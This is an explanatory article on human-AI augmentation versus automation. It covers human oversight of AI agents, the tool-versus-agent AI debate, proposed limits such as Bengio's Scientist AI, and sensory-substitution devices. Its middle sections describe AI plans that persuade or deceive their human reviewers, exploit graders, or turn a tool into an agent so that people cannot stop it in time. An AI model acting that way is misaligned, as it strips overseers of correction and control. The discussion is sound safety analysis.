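# Human-machine merger and AI as an aid to the human senses: proposals for keeping people in control

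## Augmenting people or replacing them: the basic ideas

Human-machine merger is the proposal to couple human brains with artificial intelligence (AI) so closely that the two work as one mind. Related proposals would leave the brain unchanged and restrict the AI instead. Engineers would build it to answer questions, sharpen human perception or serve as an object of study, and would not let it act on its own. Supporters of both approaches worry that machines will outperform people at most mental work and act without waiting for them. Both approaches depend on people still being able to notice when the machine is wrong and overrule it.

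By late 2026, AI systems can do most of the work on many research and programming tasks from a short instruction. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and Claude ran no measured area entirely alone. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal) were logging six hours for every hour the company's employees worked.

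### Finding a route and riding along it

A driver crossing an unfamiliar city with a paper map works out the route and steers. A satellite navigation unit plots the route for the driver, who still steers and can ignore the suggested route if a road is closed. In a self-driving car, the same person gives an address, and the car plots the route and steers.

Augmentation means using a machine to increase what a person can perceive, understand or do while the person still does the task, as when a driver uses a navigation unit. Automation means handing the task to a machine, as with a self-driving car. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, similarly defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out.

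Whether a technology augments or automates depends on which task one counts. A navigation unit augments driving but fully automates map-reading. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) treat GPS as a forerunner of AI advisers. They distinguish enhancements, which alter a person's own functioning, from mere tools such as a calculator, which gives the answer without the user having to reason it out. Their wider term, "intellectual augmentation", covers technology that improves people's decisions whether or not it changes the people themselves. A driver who has followed GPS for a year, for instance, may reach more places without getting any better at finding them.

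Engineers commonly split a task into taking in information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a machine can take over each stage to a different degree. The research group Epoch AI rates more than sixty tasks in AI research from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate them. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction; at level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises; at level 5, no human is involved. Anthropic sorts everyday use of Claude by whether people collaborate with the model (augmentation) or delegate to it (automation). Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that the split in early 2025 was 57% augmentation to 43% automation. Jack Clark, the company's co-founder, called the distinctions "subtle and emerging right now".

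Automation also changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give this as a reason to choose carefully what to automate. Someone who used to steer now watches the road for the rare moment when the car errs, which is arguably harder than steering. According to the FAA standard, people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and taking them out of active work can slow their response in an emergency and, over time, cause them to lose the skill.

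### Control and oversight

Control is the power to decide what a system does and to stop or change it. Oversight is checking a system's work well enough to catch its errors, with the power to correct them. A passenger in a self-driving car has control if they can choose the destination and reach a stop button. They also have oversight only if they would notice the car taking a wrong exit, which they might not if they were reading in the back seat.

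Researchers distinguish control from oversight in different ways. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them mainly by timing. Control works before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight reviews what has happened or sets policy, in order to detect and correct failures. By these definitions, a speed limiter is control and an audit of last month's trips is oversight. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if there is also some means of control, since an alarm is useless to a driver with no brake. One of their examples is the speedometer, which gives a driver a more accurate sense of speed than unaided perception. Such instruments make mistakes easier to see and leave the driving to the driver.

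Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. With a paper map, the driver performs the whole loop. The navigation unit senses position and does much of the deciding, and the self-driving car does the intervening as well. The passenger still sets the goal, which Chin and colleagues consider important because control exists at several levels, and a person can lose a lower one without losing those above it. Someone who no longer steers may still be fully in control of where they end up, provided the car is reliable and they can change the destination during the trip. It also follows that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when a car stalls in a tunnel and leaves its passenger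 stuck.

Three common terms describe the human's role in overseeing an automated system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In the car, the first confirms every turn, the second watches with hands near the wheel, and the third is a fleet manager who reads monthly accident figures. Confirming every turn looks safest, but it is the slowest arrangement, and people start approving decisions without checking them when decisions come fast.

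On almost any account, a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions is not overseeing them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) counts someone as an overseer only if they are systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the risk substantially. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a practical way to change the result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that where these are missing, an organisation can end up with an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

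Human oversight is limited most by time. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Mint reported that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one moment on the company's busiest internal platform. Automatic monitors check every action before it takes effect, and a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which around 50 reach a human. Machines do nearly all of the checking there, so the quality of human oversight depends on how well they select those 50 transcripts.

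### Limiting the machine or raising the person

Some proposals limit what the machine may do. The best known is tool AI, which works out answers or plans and shows them to a person who decides whether to act, whereas agent AI would act on them itself. Sensory enhancement is narrower still, since the device helps a person perceive more, or more clearly, and makes no decisions. In microscope AI, people train a capable model and study what it has learned instead of deploying it. For the driver, these would be a navigation unit, a windscreen that picks out pedestrians in the dark, and a traffic model whose inner workings city planners study to learn why certain junctions jam. In each case, the machine's output affects the road only if a person acts on it.

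The other family of proposals would raise people's own abilities. Its proponents accept that machines will become very capable and fast, and propose to join them to the brain so that people keep pace. They reason that people who do not augment themselves radically will become obsolete, an argument the entrepreneur Elon Musk has made famous. Erler and Müller observe that the details of how machines would be joined to the brain are much less clear than the motive.

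Limiting the machine works only while people are willing to give up the speed of letting it act, and the figures from Anthropic suggest that the temptation to let it act is strong. Merger doesn't require that restraint, but it removes the chance for a person to consider a suggestion and reject it.

### Licklider and Engelbart

Both ideas have precursors in two American texts from the early 1960s. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon be very tightly coupled, like the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He contrasted this with older machines that merely extended the human arm or eye, and with automated systems whose remaining operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate and were "there more to help than to be helped".

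His evidence was a log of his own working hours from the spring and summer of 1957. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours calculating to put six sets of speech intelligibility measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He acknowledged that he was the only subject. From this record he proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and handle very improbable situations, while the computer would calculate, plot graphs and test models against data.

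Licklider did not expect this division of work to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, after a "fairly long interim" of partnership. A study group working on Air Force problems had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Because he divided the work by ability, his argument weakens as machines acquire the abilities he reserved for people. Anyone who wants people to keep setting the goals after that needs a different reason, such as that the goals affect people's lives.

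Douglas Engelbart, an engineer, wrote less about the eventual outcome than about how augmentation works. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart imagined an architect at a screen three feet across, with a computer as "clerk". The architect enters floors and walls, views the building as it would look from the road, and asks about glare. The computer calculates that one window will throw a strong glare onto the road for half an hour after six on midsummer mornings. The architect, who has watched the design take shape on the screen and can go back to any part of it, decides what to do about the window.

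Engelbart treated a human and their language, artefacts (physical tools, including computers), methodology and training as one system, which he called H-LAM/T after the initials. A change in one part affects the others. To show this, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and larger when the writer hurried. Engelbart argued that a civilisation with no better pen would have kept different records and made fewer long, careful arguments. He adopted the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, but insisted that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system and that the person's native intelligence does not change.

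On this view, a driver who has never learned when navigation units go wrong is a weak point in the system, however good the unit is. Engelbart also described an "executive" capability, which plans, selects and supervises all the smaller steps and draws on habit, strategy and intuition. In his example of an architect working with a computer "clerk", the clerk had no part in this. Current AI agents plan and sequence their own steps, so they also automate the capability that Engelbart's architect used to supervise the rest of the work.

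### What a brain-computer interface is

Engelbart's architect used the computer through a keyboard and a pointer. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. *A Review of Brain-Computer Interface Technologies* (Wang, Jiang and Li, 2025) divides a typical system into four parts. Sensors acquire the signal, software called the decoder interprets it, a device such as a robotic arm carries out the command, and feedback shows the user what happened.

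In 1988 L. A. Farwell and E. Donchin introduced a spelling device controlled by brain signals. Letters on a grid flash at random while the user concentrates on one. About 300 milliseconds after the user recognises that letter's flash, the voltage at the scalp rises briefly. The software filters out noise, works out which flash drew the response and selects that letter, which the user then sees on the screen. With other systems, the user imagines moving the left or right hand, which alters the rhythms over the brain's movement areas. In 2005 Tanaka and colleagues used imagined limb movements to turn an electric wheelchair left and right.

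In all of these, the decoder uses a faint signal to make a statistical guess at what the user meant. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records from the scalp, measures signals of a few millionths of a volt. Electrodes implanted in the brain give a sharper reading, but Erler and Müller note that they carry a risk of scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage. Some BCIs need no deliberate command and instead estimate a state such as attention or fatigue. Some Chinese schools have tried EEG headbands that report pupils' attention to the teacher, but critics doubt that the readings are reliable.

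Writing to the brain means stimulating it, usually with electric current, to change its activity. Devices that both read and write were still in research and development when Erler and Müller described them. Users can catch a mistake more easily when a device reads from the brain than when it writes to it. A person who meant to type one letter and sees another on the screen knows that the decoder made an error. With stimulation, there is no such display, and the user may have to judge the result only by a sensation or a shift in mood or attention.

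## What separates a tool from an agent

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to work out safe goals for advanced AI before anyone built it. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he objected that the institute assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do most of the mental work people do) would be an agent. Karnofsky thought AGI could run as a tool instead, and that this would be extraordinarily useful and much safer.

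### One calculation, two endings

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first use an existing data set D to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also score well on P.

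Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. As he understood it, the software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting to see another, or ignore them all. The software may misread a request and rank a poor route first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery, because neither scoring the routes nor displaying the best one instructs the program to act in the real world to raise the score.

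He also wrote the tool out as a few lines of code, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, quoted in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). The code turns the user's request into a scoring function. It then uses the data to predict the outcome of each possible action, scores those outcomes, and picks the action with the highest score. The last line reports that action to the user. If a programmer changes that line to execute the action instead, the program becomes an agent.

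The proposal therefore assumes that engineers can separate the calculation from any action that follows it, and that the person reading the report will learn enough from it to reject a bad plan. Karnofsky thought the first assumption held for nearly all existing software. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score beside each. Most of the debate since then has been about the second assumption.

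### Does it matter who carries out the plan?

Yudkowsky replied that the short program leaves out everything difficult. No program can try every action, and even route planners skip most of the possibilities. Some of the faster methods guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. A system that planned across all subjects would need far bigger shortcuts, so its answer would depend partly on the user's goal and partly on which plans its search found easily. He said Karnofsky had named four components without explaining them: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good plans without checking them all, and explaining the result.

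Explaining the system's answers worried Yudkowsky as much as the search for them. A true explanation of why a chess computer recommends a pawn move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have to trust its prediction of how the protein will fold. Engineers could reward the system for accurate predictions that users understand, but that can go wrong too. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system predicts that death is near and unavoidable. The prediction comes true because the patient reads it, despairs and dies by suicide, which also ends the disease at no cost.

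Karnofsky answered in the comments with a procedure that assumes engineers have a workable approximation of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. They could write a program that computes AIXI's plan, prints it in readable form by fixed rules and answers questions about its effects, but has no code for acting on it. People would study the plan, adjust the goal until the plan looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means.

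Yudkowsky objected that AIXI might represent the world in terms no person would recognise. He also pointed out that anyone who asks about a plan's effects means the effects they care about. A plan to rescue a grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, and a system that did not know she valued it might not mention the loss. Listing every effect would not help, because the list would be too long for anyone to read.

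Karnofsky replied that he could not follow a dump of Google Maps' calculations either, yet the map lets him judge the route. That is a fair point about maps, but a driver has independent knowledge, such as which road is closed today, and a wrong turn usually wastes a few minutes. Someone reviewing a plan to cure cancer has much less to check it against, and may not discover a mistake until it has done great harm.

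Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2021, in a written debate with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. They discussed a system that makes much better plans than any human and only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked why writing plans down without acting on them would be safer. If the system designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference between the system sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and a person retyping them into an email.

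The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that the danger lies in the plan itself. If a plan were drawn at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technical goal, it argues, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, explains this danger by arguing that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, and that most ways of doing so ignore what people value. A careful reader might have to go through a huge number of plans to find a good one, and might not recognise the bad ones.

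The argument has to be about systems that search very hard for a high score, since nobody proposes to pick plans at random. Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues that a system which picks whatever plan a grader rates highest has an incentive to find plans that fool the grader. Turner thinks other designs could avoid this flaw. That is encouraging for AI safety in general but awkward for Karnofsky's definition, because "calculate which action would maximise P" describes the kind of design Turner criticises.

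In a comment on the dialogue, Ngo replied by applying the argument to tasks other than curing cancer. He wrote that it clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, and guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and asked what determines whether it holds for curing cancer. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. That would make the Riemann hypothesis safer than a cancer cure, because a mathematician needs no patients or laboratory, but it does not settle how hard a task must be to be dangerous.

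### When the best plan is to let the tool act

Even a tool that follows Karnofsky's two steps might recommend turning itself into an agent. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* (2014) that someone who asks for the best plan wants one that makes good use of the resources they control, such as money and energy. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most capable. For almost any goal, a high-scoring plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This might not be obvious from the plan. It could be a complicated scheme that turns the AI into an agent as a side effect, or one that keeps the user coming back for advice at every stage.

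A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits only the suggesting, so the program can stop on schedule and still leave behind a plan that makes it an agent. The commenter's point seems right for a fixed job such as finding a route to Tunbridge Wells, where no step of the answer requires more computing. It is much less reassuring for an open-ended request to run a company well.

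Whether the person would notice depends on the summary. Armstrong wrote in *Tools versus agents*, shortly after Karnofsky's critique, that the ability to summarise was nearly the entire problem. A real plan would consist of steps such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, so people would be judging a description of where these steps lead. If engineers reward descriptions that people later agree were good, a plan could score well by changing the people who judge it. Engineers also can't have the tool list several descriptions and pick the best, because they don't know what is being described. Armstrong thought spot checks were about the best they could do.

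Armstrong also considered how human objections would affect the search. If a plan began by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, people would become suspicious after the second death and stop. An agent could carry on without them, but the plan would be useless to a tool that relied on people. Armstrong concluded that a tool would propose only plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. One commenter was more hopeful, arguing that a search that accounts for human objections also discards plans that people would refuse outright.

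Engineers could have P measure what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what will happen once people have seen it. Only the second measure directly rewards persuasion. But any long plan works only if people stick with it, so predicting its outcome well requires predicting how they will react.

### Why people might prefer agents anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern gave two reasons why people would not keep to tools, however safe. One is economic and starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If review takes half the time of each decision at a trading firm, a faster machine can at most double the firm's speed.

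Review takes up a larger share of the work as machines improve. Suppose drafting a plan and reviewing it each take an hour. If a machine cuts the drafting to one minute, the whole job falls from 120 minutes to 61, and review takes up 98% of the time. Any significant further saving has to come from reviewing less.

A person who reviews a machine's choices may also stop contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human players mostly chose among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

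Chess favours Gwern's argument because the result is clear and a lost game hurts nobody. Where mistakes are serious, a slower process with a reviewer may still be worthwhile, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could delay the switch to agents. Gwern also lists an opposing view: *Reframing Superintelligence* (Eric Drexler, 2019) argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Karnofsky had already considered a version of the problem in which developers build agents to gain power before their rivals do. He replied that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution and that the remedy was security to stop them, thereby conceding that the definition alone won't keep anyone using tools.

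Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. An agent can always choose not to act, so given enough data it should at least match a tool. Skill at choosing actions also helps a system choose what to learn from. For example, a learner might have to find the point between 0 and 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it sees labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to get within ε of that point. If it can choose which point to have labelled next, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. For an error of one in a thousand, it needs roughly ten labels instead of a thousand.

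AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, also learned actively. It started by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

Karnofsky answered the question of data collection by saying that a tool would take its data as fixed and, where more would help, explain what it needed and why. People could approve each request at first and drop particular checks once these had proved reliable. This procedure is sensible, but it is also how a tool turns into an agent. A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post asked how anyone would prevent this when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

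The learning argument is narrower than it first appears, because Gwern defines action broadly. A neural network acts in this sense when it concentrates on one part of an image or computes for longer on a hard question, and so does a program that picks its own training examples. None of these actions requires the power to affect the outside world, for example by sending an email. That power does matter when a system can get data only by trying things in the world, as when a robot arm learns to grip.

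### Three cases that strain the definition

A driver who follows every direction from a navigation app is still using a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because the app doesn't steer the car. Gwern calls such drivers appendages of the app. When thousands of them follow the same directions, the app changes the traffic it was predicting and can make driving in an area worse for everyone. The drivers keep control, because they can turn off at any junction, but they have stopped exercising oversight. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own evidence contradicts it, can therefore give a tool the effects of an agent without any change to its code.

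A coding assistant that runs its own tests is harder to classify. When a programmer asks it to fix a bug, it edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, perhaps fifty times, and then shows the finished change for approval. Each test run is an action, so the assistant is an agent inside this loop. But the finished change is a proposal that the programmer can reject, as with a tool.

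Karnofsky allowed a tool some predetermined set of safe, simple actions for gathering data. Whether running tests belongs in that set depends on where the tests run. In a sealed copy of the project, a test can at worst waste time, but on a machine connected to a customer database, it can delete records before the programmer has seen anything to approve. So a buyer who wants to know whether the assistant is a tool should ask what it can change before anyone reviews its work.

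Mathematical proof is the most favourable case for tool AI. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

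According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. A mathematician who uses it does not have to trust the model or understand how it found the argument, but still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Nearly 400 papers came without such code, and someone has to read those in the ordinary way.

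Yudkowsky doubted that having a human read dangerous plans makes them safe, but in the 2021 debate he and Ngo agreed that theorem-proving is a less dangerous kind of task. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he would switch to working on that. He thought science was much riskier. Ngo suggested one reason was that people have to understand and judge the results. Yudkowsky added that a scientific system forms hypotheses about the real world and may have to plan experiments in it.

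A comment on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* had described an even safer theorem-prover. Its operators would give it only some axioms, its own code and the statement to prove, and would reset it after every problem so that it could never learn about people. OpenAI's model writes papers in English, which must require far more information. Its proofs are safe to use mainly because mathematicians can check them easily. Few of the other things people want from AI, such as business strategies or medical advice, can be checked as easily.

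### Which prediction came true

Karnofsky said that a tool AGI was possible and that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was generalising from the small part of software that people see. Cars apply stability control and computers reallocate memory without first getting a person's approval.

In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* invited readers to judge the dispute. One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in systems such as ChatGPT, which answered questions and then waited. But the commenter thought Gwern was winning in the end, because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Another noted that chatbots mostly understood what people meant by their requests, although writers on AI safety had worried that machines would take instructions too literally,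 as in the example of one that floods a room when told to fill a cauldron.

By late 2026, companies were selling agents to the general public. On December 2, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada within a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

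Gwern was right that people would choose to build and buy agents. A shopper, for example, wants the groceries more than a well-reasoned shopping list. Karnofsky's picture of AI as a tool did hold for the first widely used general systems, and he was right that engineers can separate the calculation from the action. The same kind of model can answer a question in a chat window or, with access to an email account, send the reply itself. But this separation also makes tool mode fragile, because someone who has built a capable tool can turn it into an agent with a modest amount of extra software.

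The switch also changes when the user makes decisions. A person using a chatbot decides about each email before it goes out, while a person who connects an account to a Dot decides once, about access, and then has to catch mistakes in messages the agent may already have sent.

### Ruling out a combination of properties

If the market favours agents, keeping AI as a tool requires laws. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, takes this approach in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. *We must not build AI to replace humans*, on the essay's website, singles out three properties: intelligence, generality and autonomy. Aguirre would allow systems that have some of these and prohibit those that combine high levels of all three until someone can guarantee that they are secure.

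Aguirre's rule handles the hard cases better than Karnofsky's two steps because each property comes in degrees. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A model that returns proofs may be highly intelligent and fairly general, but it has little autonomy. Consumer agents such as Dots are general and autonomous, so the rule would cover them if their intelligence counted as high. Legislators would have to set that threshold while the models kept improving.

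Aguirre proposes that governments track and verify how much computing power AI developers use, and cap it through law and hardware. Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would face strict liability, and safety and security requirements would rise with a system's capability and risk.

A cap on computing power limits how capable a model becomes but does little to limit its autonomy, which a developer can add later to a model that stayed under the cap. Liability could influence that later decision. Under strict liability, an injured person usually doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, so a firm that removes the human reviewer to save time has to weigh the time saved against the damages it might owe. Liability works for harms that a company can pay for, but it would do nothing after a catastrophe that left no functioning courts.

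According to the subtitle of Aguirre's later essay, *Control Inversion*, superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it" to whoever built them. If that is true, a government gains nothing by winning the race to build them, and has a selfish reason to hold back. But this doesn't apply to ordinary agents. A business that lets one answer its email today benefits immediately, and each business that does so makes it more profitable to develop the next, slightly more capable agent.

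### Removing the search for a plan

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of modern neural networks, would remove an AI's own goals as well as the execution step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of how uncertain they are. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

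In outline, the system weighs every theory by how well the data support it:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(answer, if the theory is true) × P(theory, given the data)

One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail on agents that other people have built. In an invented example, an agent is about to run a command on a company's servers. The Scientist AI assigns 80% probability to a theory under which the command has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and 20% to a theory under which the chance is 30%. The overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. If the company's limit is 5%, the guardrail blocks the command. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 1% and allowed the command.

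Karnofsky's tool still searches for the highest-scoring action, which is what Yudkowsky and Armstrong objected to. A Scientist AI would only estimate the results of a given action. But a user could restore the search by asking it about ten thousand plans in turn and keeping the one with the best predicted result, as the loop in Karnofsky's code does. The patient who reads a forecast of their own death is also a problem for any system whose predictions people see.

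Training a system to explain and predict also might not keep it free of goals. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about a closely related question in 2021. Ngo expected that a system trained mostly to answer questions would lack many of the traits it needs to pursue goals in the world, because training would do little to develop them. Yudkowsky compared such a system to an AI that has only driven red cars but has nearly all the skill needed to drive a blue one.

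Gwern thought the danger was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at playing the part of an agent. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Bengio and colleagues try to keep their system from playing that part by having it explain the world instead of imitating or pleasing people. Their 2025 paper proposes a design and a research plan, so it can't show whether that difference would persist in a very capable trained system.

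### Who would enforce it

Aguirre's limits require governments to track computing hardware and punish companies that exceed the caps. Governments would also need to cooperate across borders, since a developer in a country without caps would gain the advantage that Gwern describes. A Scientist AI guardrail requires the companies that run agents to install it and to leave its threshold unchanged when it blocks something profitable. Companies might accept this more readily than human review, because a machine can check an action much faster than a person can. But the person in charge would then depend on a second machine to judge the first, and would have to notice when the second was wrong.

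Models that anyone can download are the hardest to cover. Whoever has the file can add the code for taking actions and leave out the guardrail, and the original developer can't withdraw access. A legal limit on these models would have to apply before release, when a regulator can still see who is training the model and how much computing power they are using.

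## AI as an extension of the senses

A Scientist AI would still tell people what a plan is likely to do. Sensory enhancement gives the machine a smaller role, in which it is allowed to change what a person perceives but not to choose what the person does. For example, a windscreen that highlights pedestrians in the dark helps a driver see them sooner, but the driver still has to brake.

### Telescopes and feedback loops

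John Flach, who studies how people control complex systems, observes in *AI: Putting Humans into Control* (2024) that people usually imagine AI taking over the controls while humans supervise. He thinks this arrangement may be reasonable for simple or even complicated work, but wrong for complex or chaotic situations. There he would use AI like a telescope or microscope, to pull out patterns that people could not otherwise perceive. In a flood, for example, AI might turn thousands of gauge readings and emergency calls into a map of where the water is rising fastest, and the emergency manager would decide which streets to evacuate.

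Flach places AI in the first step of the OODA loop, the strategist John Boyd's model in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. But he also wants the richer observations to shape how people orient themselves and frame the decision. A flood map is useful only if it changes someone's view of the flood, but that also means the machine influences the decision. If the map leaves out streets that have no gauges, the manager may send no boats there.

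The engineer Steve Mann, who had been building and wearing computers for more than 20 years by 2001, calls his approach humanistic intelligence. *Wearable Computing* (Mann, 2001) defines it as the intelligence that a person and a computer produce together when the person is part of the computer's feedback loop. The computer is always on and within reach, and it is designed for a wearer who is busy with something else, such as walking downstairs.

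Signals can pass in both directions between the person, the computer and their surroundings, which makes six paths. Mann names each path after a property that the device should have:

| Between | Property | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person and surroundings | Unmonopolizing | The device does not cut the wearer off from the world |
| Person and surroundings | Unrestrictive | The wearer can do other things while using it |
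| Computer and person | Observable | The wearer can perceive its output almost all the time |
| Person and computer | Controllable | The wearer can take over at any moment |
| Surroundings and computer | Attentive | The device senses what is around it |
| Computer and surroundings | Communicative | The wearer can use it to reach other people |

The observable and controllable paths matter most for keeping a person in charge. In Mann's example, someone presses Enter by accident and the computer starts opening 50 documents. The user can see what is happening but needs a Halt button to stop it.

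*Sousveillant Cities and Media*, by Mann, Havens and colleagues, also links the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, citing a 2013 paper that the two wrote with Mann. It describes the idea as a machine sensing a person while the person senses the machine. For example, a cyclist who presses the brake immediately feels the bicycle respond. A modern car, by contrast, may record its driver's speed for the police or an insurer, yet most drivers know little about how the car works.

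Flach's analogy describes AI's role in the task, while Mann's paths set conditions for noticing and correcting its mistakes. One condition, that the link between what goes into the device and what it does be "clearly and continuously visible to the user", is hard to meet with current AI. A neural network that separates one voice from a crowd can play the result at once, but the wearer can't tell why it kept one sound and removed another.

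### Learning to use an added sense

The neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita argued that people see when the brain interprets signals. According to *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind*, he reasoned that blind people who had lost only the use of their eyes could receive visual information through another sense. Researchers call this sensory substitution.

Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues tested the idea with a television camera and a dental chair. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes a square of 400 vibrators in the back of the chair, each of which buzzed when its part of the camera's picture was bright. The researchers tried it on 30 blind people and more than 50 sighted people, though not everyone did every task.

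People learned much faster when they controlled the camera. With a fixed camera and no corrections, they were still close to guessing after 60 attempts to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. When they could sweep the camera across the shapes and learned of each mistake, they got every answer right by their third block of 18 attempts. People felt a buzzing on their backs when the camera was fixed, but described objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Moving the camera also let them check a first impression.

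Seven people who had been blind from birth each spent more than 40 hours in the chair. They needed up to 15 minutes to recognise an object such as a telephone the first time, but often less than ten seconds by the fifth. They could also describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. Fine detail was harder, and some users took many more hours to make out the features of a face. When experienced blind users judged which way a checkerboard tilted, they were right 83% of the time and took 8.4 seconds, compared with 97% and 2.8 seconds for sighted people looking at a screen.

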